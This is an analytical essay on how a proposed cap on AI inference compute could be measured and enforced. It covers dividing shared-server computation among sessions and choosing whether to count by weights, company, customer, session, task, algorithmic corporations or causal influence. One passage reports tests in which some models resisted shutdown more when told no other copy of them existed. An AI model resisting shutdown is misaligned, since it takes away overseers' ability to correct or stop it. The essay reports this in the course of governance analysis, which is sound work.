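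Google's own developer tools deserve more attention than any outside customer, because Aguirre most wants to slow down AI work that speeds up AI development. Pichai said that use of the tools grew from half a trillion tokens a day in March to more than three trillion in May, doubling every few weeks, and created a "feedback loop" that helped improve the model. The tools were at 7% of the cap, a little under four doublings away from it. But that total covers many engineers' separate tasks, so whether Google was anywhere near the cap again depends on which computation is counted together.

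The rest of the traffic includes agents as well as people chatting. 邢 also reported that An Xiaopeng, a vice-president at Alibaba Cloud, believes agents' token use first overtook people's in February 2026 and was five times as large by August. By that estimate, agents now account for about five sixths of tokens. Most of these agents could still be working alone for separate users, in which case the traffic would resemble Strangers with more activity in each session.

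### Why a different number would not help

Changing the cap's value would not avoid the counting problem, because chat services and agent teams overlap across the whole range of computation use. A cap low enough to restrict a thousand-agent team would have to be below about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A chat service reaches that level with a thousand replies in progress at once, so if the cap applied to fleets, it would shut down nearly every commercial provider before it restricted a large research team at a smaller company. Raising the cap to spare the chat services would exempt every known team.

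With the cap at 10^20, a rule that counts by session, task or customer would restrict almost nobody today. Even if the estimates for the largest customers were ten times too low, those customers would still use only about a quarter of the cap. This isn't necessarily an objection to the proposal, because Aguirre means the limit as a backstop against a runaway, and a company that used a million H100-class chips on a single research project could reach ten times the cap. A rule that counted by project would constrain only the few organisations with fleets of that size. If the rule counted the whole fleet instead, Google might already have had to turn away ordinary searches and chats in May 2026.

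## Dividing a shared server's computation among its users

Any rule that counts something smaller than a whole fleet requires a figure for each session's share of the servers it runs on. A provider can calculate how many arithmetic operations a session uses fairly exactly from its token counts. Energy and chip time are much harder to divide. Some computation, such as processing a prompt that thousands of sessions share, doesn't clearly belong to any one session on any of these measures.

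### How a server handles a request

A server handles a request in two phases: prefill, in which it reads the prompt, and decode, in which it writes the reply. It can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because it has them all in advance. It stores results called "keys" and "values" in the KV cache, for attention to use during decode. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the cache's size at 800 kilobytes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a request of about 2,000 tokens.

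In a simple batching scheme, a new request waits until every request already in the batch has finished. Orca, a serving system published by Yu and colleagues in 2022, introduced continuous batching, in which requests join and leave between steps, according to *Sangam* (2026). A year later, Kwon and colleagues built vLLM to use memory more efficiently. Earlier systems reserved enough cache for the longest reply a request might produce, so token data filled only 20% to 38% of the space. vLLM allocates cache in small blocks as a reply grows, so more requests fit in a batch. It handled two to four times as much traffic at the same latency.

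Prefilling a long prompt can also stall everyone else's replies for seconds. To avoid this, some servers now cut prompts into chunks and process each chunk alongside other users' decode steps. Others run prefill and decode on separate chips, which *SUN* (2026) describes as a common design. With this design, even a short chat uses at least two groups of chips and shares both with other users.

### The arithmetic of one session

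Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for a model with ordinary attention:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

The first term is the one used above for whole fleets, and the second adds attention, which grows with the length of the conversation. A session's total is the sum over the tokens the server actually processes, leaving out any whose results it already has in the cache. Nothing in the formula refers to the other requests in the batch. (Batching can slightly change the rounding in a neighbour's results, but that is a question about influence and adds no arithmetic.)

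*EvoRouter* (2026) drops the attention term because the weights accounted for more than 95% of the FLOP in its experiments. This approximation fails for long agent sessions. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded 43 developers using coding agents and found that a median step had about 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an internal width (heads × head size) of 8,000. Processing the 1,089 new tokens then takes 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP for the weights and 2.5 × 10^14 for attention, because attention compares each new token with the whole history.

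The attention term also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, its V4-Pro model needs 27% as much computation per token as its earlier V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. A regulator would need a separate formula for each model, and for closed models only the developer could supply it.

Converting FLOP into FLOP/s is also difficult because a session's rate varies widely. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 took 158 milliseconds to prefill a 7,142-token prompt and 6.7 milliseconds for an ordinary decode step. By the formula's first term, a session runs at about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s during prefill and 2 × 10^12 during decoding, a factor of 300. A cap would therefore have to specify an averaging period. If that period were a fraction of a second,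 pasting in a long document would look like a burst of dangerous activity.

### Why energy and chip time are harder

An inspector can measure energy without trusting the provider's software, but energy is a poor basis for counting because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of tokens produced. The same paper reported that one decode step took 2.66 joules with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256, so 256 times as many tokens took only about 3.4 times the energy. In a small batch, most of the energy goes to reading the model's weights, which happens once for all the requests.

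The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a batch's energy use among its requests. To calculate it, one adds the requests to the batch one at a time, notes how much the energy rises with each, and averages each request's increase over all possible orders. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured it directly by running every possible subset of eight requests. They found that splitting energy in proportion to tokens assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, a follow-up from the same group, showed that the exact calculation reduces to assigning each request the energy for its own work plus an equal part of the shared energy in every step it joins.

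Even this careful split would be a strange basis for a cap, because a request's share depends on the other requests in its batch. When the group served the same 32 requests in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, their fair shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their original values. A customer could exceed an energy-based limit at night and comply during the day with the same work, because fewer other users are online at night to share the energy used to read the model's weights.

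Computation can also be divided by chip time, which gives a different answer. Urista (2026), in *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, ran four simulated customers on one H100. One of them, a search tool with long prompts and short answers, was responsible for 17% to 19% of the bill when Urista divided it by tokens, but only about 5% when the cost of each moment of chip time was split equally among the requests in progress. Urista considers neither figure the true one.

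FLOP is therefore the easiest of these quantities to divide, though dividing it requires records that only the provider has. The chip's own instruments are a poor check on those records. In Urista's test, the chip's reported utilisation rose only from 97% at the lightest load to 99% as throughput increased sevenfold.

### One cached prompt, ten thousand sessions

Many sessions begin with the same text. A company's chatbot, for example, might start every conversation with identical instructions, known as a system prompt. The server can prefill that text once and let later sessions reuse the KV cache. This saves a lot of computation, but it is unclear which client the shared computation should be attributed to. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) left that question to future research.

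Suppose 10,000 sessions use the same 10,000-token system prompt, each session adds 1,000 tokens of its own, and the model has 100 billion active parameters. Processing the prompt takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and processing each session's own tokens takes 2 × 10^14. These figures leave out attention, which would add a tenth or less.

| Rule | FLOP charged to the first session | FLOP charged to each later session | Total |
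|---|---|---|---|
| First user pays | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 | 2.002 × 10^18 |
| Equal shares | 2.002 × 10^14 | 2.002 × 10^14 | 2.002 × 10^18 |
| As if nothing were cached | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^19 |

Assigning the prompt's computation to the first user who sends it is the only one of these rules that matches the arithmetic the chips perform in each second. It is also arbitrary, since the first session is assigned eleven times as much computation as the next for the same service, and a customer could avoid this by having somebody else send the prompt first.

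Under the Shapley value, sessions that share a prompt split its computation equally. In tests with cached prompts, the follow-up paper from Luo's group found errors of about 1% or less for equal shares and 2% to 13% for assigning all the computation to the first user. But nobody knows how many sessions will share a prompt until the last one has used it, so equal shares can only be calculated after the computation is done. The delay is usually short. In two Alibaba clusters that serve coding agents, *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that about 90% of reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds of the previous use. A provider could therefore calculate the shares within minutes, which is soon enough for billing but less suitable for enforcing per-second limits.

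For a cap, though, the choice between these two rules hardly matters. If all the sessions belong to one system, as in Team, the total is the same under both rules. If they belong to strangers, each session's equal share of the prompt's computation is a thousandth of the session's own computation.

Whether cached tokens count in full matters far more. If they do, the figure depends only on the session's own text, and nobody can lower it by warming up the cache. But it then includes arithmetic that never took place, which makes it eleven times too high in the example and far more inflated for agents. The median coding step from *TraceLab* would count as 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP instead of 4.7 × 10^14, about 80 times as much. Ten thousand agents each taking one such step every eight seconds would use 0.6% of Aguirre's cap if only the actual arithmetic counted, and 47% if cached tokens counted in full.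 So a regulator could bring large agent teams close to the cap by counting cached tokens in full, without changing the number in the law.

The actual arithmetic has a weakness of its own, since it depends on whether the text is still in the cache. *TraceLab* found that developers often took so long to reply that the server had discarded their history. Such misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as genuinely new text did. Other customers can cause misses too. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) describes how one group of users can fill the cache with long new prompts and push out everyone else's entries, which the server must then recompute at the others' expense. It proposes holding each group responsible for the blocks it brings in. (Sharing a cache can also leak information between users, a separate problem that concerns isolation.)

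### Discarded drafts, experts, adapters and idle chips

Servers also compute tokens that nobody receives. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. As *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) points out, the main model has to verify every drafted token, including those it rejects. In tests on a code-writing agent, *AgentSpec* (2026) found that the main model rejected between 26% and 89% of drafted tokens, depending on the method. At 89%, the main model checks about nine drafted tokens for each one it keeps, so a count based on delivered text would miss a lot of computation.

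Assigning the drafts is easy because each belongs to one reply. Deciding whether to count the rejected ones is harder. They make a reply arrive sooner without making it better, which is some reason to leave them out. But Aguirre's rate limit is partly about speed, and an exemption for discarded tokens would be hard to confine to drafts. An agent that tries hundreds of approaches and keeps one also discards most of what it computes, and a cap should count that kind of search.

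Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. In each layer, a token uses 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses. The experts are the same size, so each token requires the same amount of arithmetic whichever experts it uses, and the session formula works unchanged. If the formula used total parameters instead of active ones, it would overstate the computation by a factor of about 33.

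Memory traffic is harder to divide because the amount a request adds depends on which experts the other requests in its batch use. If tokens were routed among the 384 experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that one token would make the server read 1.6% of them, a batch of 64 tokens about 63%, and a batch of 256 about 98%. The Shapley method can divide the traffic from reading each expert among the requests that used it, but this requires a log of every routing decision.

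Some customers want their own version of a model. Instead of loading a full copy for each, a provider can use LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose output the server adds to the base model's. An adapter is usually about 1% of the model's size, and typical systems keep thousands of them for one base model, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Requests for different adapters can share a batch. The server does the base model's calculation for the whole batch together and then each request's adapter calculation separately, according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026).

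In theory, this adds about 1% to a session's arithmetic. In practice, there is also some overhead that no single customer causes. *LoRazor* (2026) found that a batch of 256 requests ran more slowly the more distinct adapters it contained, because existing software reserves space for all 256 requests for each adapter, even if only a few requests use it. A regulator could divide that overhead among customers by convention or ignore it.

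Idle chips do no arithmetic, so they don't count toward a cap on arithmetic performed, but under a cap on capacity they have to be assigned to someone. Luo and colleagues argue that the power a chip draws by being switched on shouldn't be attributed to any request. The group's follow-up paper includes that power for as long as the chip is serving, when it makes up 24% to 46% of the energy. Urista recommends reporting idle capacity on a separate line and stating the policy for dividing it. The policy can decide the result, as in one of Urista's simulations, where the unassigned share of the bill was 84.5% or 9.1% depending only on how the accounts treated unused memory.

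Real fleets can draw a lot of power even when they serve few requests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied an agent platform with more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the chips' power draw stayed at 80%.

### From sessions to agents

Adding up sessions requires knowing which requests form a session and which sessions work together. Providers have limited information about this. The model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent must resend its whole history at every turn, as *Vesta* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues note that the requests carry no session identifier, that the provider doesn't see the agent's internal logic, and that a proxy may hide where a request came from.

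Each request normally begins with the full text of the one before, so a provider can link requests into sessions. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the sessions in their traces this way, using hashes (scrambled fingerprints) of the prompts, the turn number and an opaque user ID that could stand for one person or a whole organisation.

The same method can sometimes link one agent to another. Sub-agents often start with a copy of their parent agent's context, so their prompts share a long opening. But so do the prompts of unrelated users of the same product. Everyone running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the same template at the start of a session, and such templates accounted for 18% to 20% of the cache reuse that Wang and colleagues found. A matching opening is good evidence of a common parent only if the match continues past the template into text that one customer wrote.

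Whoever runs the agents can see much more. Zheng and colleagues had the platform's own records, which distinguish requests from tasks (work towards one goal) and tasks from sessions. From 11.7 million requests, they drew graphs showing which request led to which, including where one agent called another. Only 0.225% of pairs of sibling requests overlapped in time, so a task with many branches usually had a much lower peak rate on this platform than if its branches had run at once. This may not hold for a team of agents built to work in parallel.

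An agent's own software can keep an even fuller record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a log format for prompts, reasoning, replies, and every tool call and its results. But the format produces one log per session and makes a stable agent identifier optional. Whoever runs the software holds the logs at first, and that may be the customer rather than the provider.

Customers' records also have gaps. Companies often send their AI traffic through a gateway that logs it by team, and that log would be the natural place to total up a project like Mixed. In an invented but realistic month of accounts, Urista had one research team call the providers directly, so the gateway recorded only 72% of the spending. Labels can be missing or misleading too. When only the lead part of each model installation had an owner's label, 66% of the bill for the company's own servers had no owner. Using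 another label where the owner's was missing cut that to 4%, but it assigned 61% of the bill to the name of a software package.

An API key, the password a program uses to reach a model, identifies an account, but an account may hold one project or hundreds. Links between agents are hardest to find when they pass through storage that the provider doesn't run. Anthropic's Fermat agents, for example, shared a database. If an outside customer ran the same team, one agent's lemma would reach another as text returned by a tool, and the two agents' prompts might begin differently. The provider could search its logs for matching passages, but it would also find matches whenever unrelated customers' agents opened the same web page.

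## Six possible units to count: weights, data centre, company, customer, session, task

Providers can work out each session's FLOP/s, but a regulator still has to decide which sessions to add together. Philosophers haven't settled how to count these systems either. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the writing about language models assumes an answer to what counts as one model without offering a framework for counting them. They propose a framework with four levels. A cap needs only a unit large enough to include a dangerous concentration of computation and small enough to exclude unrelated people.

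### Weights, data centres and companies

The simplest rule would count all inference on one set of weights as one system. A regulator would need little more than a log of which model each server ran and how much it computed. But the rule would make Strangers one system, because its ten million unrelated chats use the same model. It would also group Team's ten thousand coordinated agents together, but only along with everyone else's use of that model. Mixed, whose owner divides one project among three companies' models, would become a small part of three systems.

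A company could also get under this cap without computing any less. Suppose it runs one model at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If it makes two slightly fine-tuned versions and spreads its users evenly over the three, each set of weights runs at 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s and complies. The EU treats the original provider's later changes as part of the same model, and a similar rule would close this gap for providers. It wouldn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can alter and run where nobody adds up the copies' computing.

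A rule based on data centres would count all inference at one site as one system. An inspector could check the chips and the power supply without trusting the provider's software. But a site can hold several companies' work, and a company can divide one project among several sites. A project running at 10^20 FLOP/s across ten equal sites would count as ten systems running at 10^19 FLOP/s each.

A more careful version would count the chips that can exchange data with one another, a boundary that the hardware locks described in *Keep the Future Human* could enforce. This suits training, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but agents can cooperate with far less. A message of a thousand tokens is about four kilobytes of text, and one agent can leave it in a database for another to pick up. A lock strict enough to stop that would probably also stop the servers from sending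 replies to customers.

Counting by company would treat everything on a provider's fleet as one system, so Strangers would again become one giant system. The data would come from the provider's own totals. The rule would cover Team but wouldn't necessarily slow it down, because a provider over the limit could turn away ordinary chats and keep serving the firm with ten thousand agents, which may well be its most profitable customer. Mixed would again be split three ways.

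### Customers and sessions

A customer rule counts all of one customer's sessions as one system. Large providers can already trace requests to an account, so most of the data needed already exists. The rule counts Strangers as ten million tiny systems and Team as one system at 10^20 FLOP/s, as a cap's supporters would want. It would wrongly combine unrelated projects at a big company, but even the largest known customers seem to be far below the cap.

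"Customer" would have to be defined carefully. If another firm rents the model and sells Strangers as its own chatbot, the provider has a single customer with ten million chats, so the rule would have to treat that firm's users as the customers. A provider would also have to count as its own customer. Anthropic's thousand-agent team and Google's developer tools both ran in-house, and a rule limited to paying customers would exempt the AI research that Aguirre most wants to slow.

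Counting by customer misses Forum, where agents belonging to many owners exchange messages in public. The nearest real example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook.

Even finding the owners is difficult. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned agents, and 31% of them had no followers, which suggests that people had created them only for Moltbook. Among 22,020 agents from the first weeks of the site, 6,823 belonged to 1,448 groups of three or more with nearly the same name. If each group had one operator, a regulator would count at most 16,645 operators instead of 22,020 agents. Some of the matches are probably coincidence, though, since one group contained 125 agents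 called some version of "Gpt".

Even a complete list of owners would not show how one owner's agents influence another's. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that a few malicious people could affect large numbers of Moltbook agents at once, often without the owners' knowledge. It is less clear how much the agents ordinarily affect one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile early posts in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no reciprocity or argument, and traced much of the agents' behaviour to their instructions.

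These findings are compatible. The agents react to what they read but show little sign of dividing up work or building on one another's results as Team does, so counting them separately seems right for now. Moltbook also uses very little compute relative to the cap. Even if every post and comment had appeared within one month, and each took 100,000 tokens of fresh processing on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the site would have averaged about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the cap.

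The session rule, the narrowest, counts each session as its own system. A provider can usually reconstruct sessions from its logs. The rule almost never joins users who should be counted separately, but it misses Team, because none of Team's agents is near the cap alone. If an agent did get near the cap, its software could hand half the work to a new session. The programmer also largely decides where a session ends. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so a rule that each agent must be unique is unenforceable without tying agents to particular hardware.

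### Tasks

A task rule would count all the sessions that work together towards one goal as one system, whichever models they run on. It gives the desired answer for Strangers, Team and Mixed. It also fits Aguirre's purpose best, because a runaway would come from a lot of computation on one line of research, whichever accounts and machines it used.

The words "work together" matter because a rule based only on similar goals would group together ten thousand chemists who each asked a chatbot for a better battery on the same afternoon. A regulator would need evidence that somebody divides the work or combines the results. Whoever runs the agents may have this evidence, but a provider that only rents out the model usually doesn't.

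Tasks can also contain other tasks. In Anthropic's Fermat project, each lemma was a separate task. A firm near the cap would prefer to count each lemma separately, because each is smaller than the whole project.

| Unit | Strangers | Team | Forum | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One system | One, together with all other users of the model | One per model | Part of three systems |
| Data centre | One per site | One per site | Split by site | Split by site |
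| Company | One system | One, together with the provider's other work | One per provider | Part of three systems |
| Customer | Ten million | One system | One per owner | One if the providers pool records, otherwise three |
| Session | Ten million | Ten thousand | One per session | One per session |
| Task | Ten million | One system | One per owner's task, unless owners cooperate | One system |

### Thin and thick identity

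*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the problem of grouping AIs by their goals. Arbel and Salib, who are law professors, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are concerned with liability. When an AI causes harm, a court has to know which AI did it.

In their opening example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using nearby connections, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

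Thin identity would connect every AI action to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide the connection, since starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity. A rule that counts by customer depends on thin identity, because the people applying it have to know whose sessions they are adding up.

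Thick identity would sort AIs into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. The argument for it is that punishing principals is not always enough, because they may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what their agents would do. The law can fine a shop whose employee attacks someone, but it must also be able to punish the employee. AI agents pursue goals and adjust to obstacles, so Arbel and colleagues think penalties could change their behaviour too, whether or not they are conscious. But a penalty works only if it reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm.

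They explain this with two identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat the pair as one agent.

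Team resembles the second pair of twins. Its agents presumably don't mind which of them finishes a piece of work, so penalizing one of them would achieve little. Strangers is harder because Arbel and colleagues leave open whether all copies of a model might share the same underlying goals, such as being helpful and honest. They cite tests in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that no other copy of them existed, which suggests that at least some models extend their concern to their copies. If every copy has the same goals, ten million unrelated chats could count as one agent under thick identity, as they do under the weights rule. The test for a cap should therefore be whether sessions combine their work, not whether they share values.

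Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties in finding the right units. In a swarm, it is unclear whether an agent and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. Agents built on different companies' models can also act together, as in Mixed. An agent may receive new weights, instructions and context until nothing of the original remains, like the ship of Theseus. Some instances last for minutes and others for years. A developer can copy the weights alone or include a whole conversation, and either copy might count as a continuation of the original. Researchers can't yet read goals from a model's weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour, which can look the same when goals differ.

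A limit on FLOP/s avoids part of this, because the regulator only has to know which computations belong together now, not whether today's agent is the same one as last year's. That question matters for Aguirre's limit on total computation, because the total could build up over months while the agent changes. *Governable Individuals* (2026) proposes an identity for robots and other embodied agents that keep learning, attached to the individual agent instead of the model or network. This might help keep a running total, but it would count Team as ten thousand individuals.

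### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would give AIs a reason to sort themselves, rather than trying to measure goals directly. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, a unique number and the keys that let others check its digital signature.

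The owner gives a private key to an AI manager, which can then issue limited tokens to other AIs. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. Every official action carries a signature, so an investigator can trace the tokens back to the A-corp and its owner. The law would recognise no AI below the A-corp, so the A-corp couldn't blame a sub-agent for what happened. Owners would normally risk only their stake, but courts could reach their other assets if they had used the company for fraud, mixed its money with their own or given it too little capital.

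Ownership supplies thin identity, and the A-corp's control of resources is supposed to produce thick identity. An AI needs money and computation to achieve anything, so a manager has good reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. If managers choose badly, their A-corps will lose assets and eventually run out of computation. In the long run, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

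That is an economic prediction, and it could take years to come true. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but it doesn't test whether AIs would sort themselves by goal. A cap would have to work from the first day, including on A-corps whose agents have conflicting goals.

### Could an A-corp be the unit for a cap?

An A-corp would own or rent the computation its AIs use, so its account is an obvious place to measure that computation. The proposed registry could already record that an agent may commit its A-corp to no more than $10,000, and it could also record a computing allowance. Each provider would check the signature on a request and report the FLOP/s under the A-corp's registry number. Mixed would then count as one system, because all three companies would report under the same registry number. Team would too, provided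 the firm ran it through a single A-corp.

The number of systems in Strangers depends on how the chatbot is set up. In the example from Arbel and colleagues, a user's personal assistant has its own A-corp, which would give ten million small systems. If the provider ran the whole service through one A-corp, there would be a single large system.

Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that take public-facing actions, but this could also miss the AIs for which a cap matters most. A team of AIs doing internal research at a laboratory might never sign a contract or buy anything, so it might not need an A-corp. For a cap to cover such teams, the registration requirement would have to extend to any large use of computation.

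The larger problem is that one owner could form many A-corps. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues say they expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, and they point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has no legal limit on the size of each subsidiary. Under a cap, a firm that wanted 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s would need only three A-corps, and the extra registration fees would be small compared with the cost of the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

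The incentives that hold an A-corp together wouldn't prevent the split either. A manager avoids sharing assets with AIs that have different goals, but it loses little by sharing them with exact copies of itself in a second company. The two managers wouldn't mind which of them succeeded. The proposal also lets one A-corp give tokens to another, so they could keep working together. Courts could make an owner pay for harm when a company is a sham, but that wouldn't by itself add the companies' computation together.

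A cap could deal with the simplest version by adding up all the A-corps with the same owner, since the registry discloses owners. The unit would then be the owner, and the A-corp would still be useful, mainly as a better customer account that works across providers. It is harder to decide when A-corps with different owners should count together, which depends on legal tests of control and agreement. Arbel and colleagues mention a licence that ties an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, as one option for voters worried about AI's economic power. That limit would need the same rule for related companies.

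Argentina has come closest to creating something like an A-corp. In *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, Stanciuc (2026) described a government bill for companies that AI agents could run, with the power to sign contracts and hold assets. Human shareholders would be optional, so a regulator trying to group several such companies by owner might find none. Even the most autonomous type would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

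The government later retreated further. In August, the leader of its Senate bloc said every automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or another legal entity, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). If another company is enough, tracing responsibility for an AI's actions could lead to a second company instead of a human. The final wording was still under discussion at the time, and ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) described the plan as a bill in late September.

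### Combining the rules

No single unit is both easy to measure and close to what a cap is meant to limit, but a regulator could use the easily measured ones to decide where to look. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a provider whose entire fleet runs below that rate can't be hosting a system above the cap on its own. In a larger fleet, a customer whose total is below the cap can't be running a task above it there. The regulator would have to examine tasks only for the few remaining customers, and for projects that might be spread across several customers or providers.

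This suggests a rule that counts all of a customer's sessions together by default. A customer could ask to have them counted as separate tasks by showing that the work was unrelated, and a regulator could count several customers as one by showing that they were coordinating on a single task.

Team would count as one system without anyone having to examine its goals. If the firm claimed that its agents had ten thousand separate objectives, it would have to show that the agents had no common coordinator or shared results. This is better for a regulator than a bare test of "a common objective", under which the regulator would have to disprove the firm's description. A company reselling a chatbot could use the same exception honestly, because its records would show ten million users with separate accounts.

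The regulator can handle Mixed if it is large. Suppose it runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, divided equally among the three providers. Each provider would measure 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 33 times Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18, and the regulator would find the same customer in three reports. Few other customers would reach that level, since with a model of 100 billion active parameters it takes about 430 billion tokens a day.

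The rule is weakest when customers coordinate and each stays below the reporting level. A little over a hundred customers just below that level could together exceed the cap without appearing in any report. The evidence that they were cooperating might be in a database that none of their providers runs.

A second, higher limit on each provider's whole fleet could serve as a backstop. If it were 10^21 FLOP/s, no hidden group using one provider could exceed that rate. But Google's total for May 2026 is already about 10^21 FLOP/s on the highest assumptions, so the limit would have to rise with ordinary traffic, which would allow larger groups to go undetected.

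Forum would still count as separate customers unless a regulator could show that they were coordinating on a task. If their agents began building on one another's work without any agreement between the owners, there might be no coordination to show. To cover this case, a rule would have to treat one agent's influence on another as enough to link them.

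## Counting by what influenced an output

Aguirre's definition of the inference rate already treats influence as the link between computations. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he starts from a single output instead of sorting sessions into systems. He traces everything that could have affected that output and adds up the computation, no matter who ran it.

### The definitions

The *compute causal graph* of an output contains every digital computation for which a different result "could potentially change" that output. It includes inference, the preparation of the model's input and data, and training. If an input came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's computations, tracing back to where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". In doubtful cases, Aguirre would count any computation that came before the output and could physically have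 affected it, unless there is a clear reason to believe that the output was independent of it.

*Output Compute* is the total in the graph, including the training of every network involved. The *Inference Compute Rate* applies to a series of outputs:

rate = computation used to produce the next output / time between the two outputs

Training adds the same amount to every output's total, so it drops out of the rate as long as the weights stay the same.

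The idea of counting a causal history is older than the essay. *Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 forum post by a writer known as davidad, proposed limits on training runs that would count all the computation in a run's history back to September 2021. If a developer fine-tuned a model that had already been fine-tuned from another, all three training runs would count. Davidad's cut-off is a date, which is easier to check because nobody has to judge how much a human contributed. Text that provably existed before September 2021 needs no further tracing. But the cut-off becomes less useful every year, because a page someone wrote by hand in 2026 gets no exemption.

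### Two worked examples

Suppose a chatbot with 100 billion active parameters writes a 500-token answer in 5 seconds. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the answer takes 10^14 FLOP, an average of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Now suppose a coordinator using the same model waits while 1,000 agents write 50,000 tokens each over 500 seconds, and then answers from their reports. The agents' work takes 1,000 × 50,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^19 FLOP. Any of it could have changed the answer, so the rate is 10^19 / 500 = 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousand times the chat's. (If each report is 1,000 tokens long, reading them all adds only 2%.)

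The second result would be the same if the agents ran on three companies' models or had a thousand different owners. Mixed therefore needs no special treatment, and Forum's agents count towards one another's outputs once they read one another's posts.

The method doesn't require counting systems, and its figures for different outputs can include the same computation. If ten coordinators read the same thousand reports, each of their ten answers gets a rate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, although the agents wrote the reports only once. This overlap is acceptable for a limit on each output, but a regulator couldn't add up the figures to get a fleet's total.

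The direction of influence also matters. A coordinator that sends orders to 1,000 agents and never reads their results is in each agent's graph, but the agents aren't in one another's. If each agent attacks a different company's computers, the method gives a thousand separate rates of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s and no large one. A task rule would count this group together, because somebody divided the work among them.

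The time between outputs is also an unreliable measure because the operator partly controls it. A team that finished in 500 seconds but withheld its answer until 5,000 seconds had passed would report a tenth of the rate, even though it had computed just as fast. An honest team could overstate its rate by accident. If its coordinator printed "still working" one second before the answer, dividing by that second would give 10^19 FLOP/s. A cap would need to measure the computations in the graph as they happen, regardless of when the output appears.

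### The shortcut for clusters

Tracing a full graph for every reply would be an enormous job, and Aguirre also gives approximations. For a single network doing inference steadily, he takes the rate to be roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it.

That shortcut suits a cluster running one experiment. But on a shared fleet running at 10^20 FLOP/s, it gives every chat the whole fleet's rate, which is five million times the 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s that the causal definition gives the chat described above. Even if "cluster" meant only a group of eight H100s, which can perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s by Aguirre's conversion, the shortcut would overstate the chat's rate by a factor of 400.

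Aguirre calls the causal tally the "ground truth", so the definition should presumably prevail. But his enforcement plan relies on clusters. Any fast-connected cluster *capable* of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor, and whoever has custody of the hardware would report the total computation performed on it. A chatbot company might report 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for its fleet. The company would be at twice the legal limit or a tiny fraction of it, depending on which sentence of the appendix a court applied.

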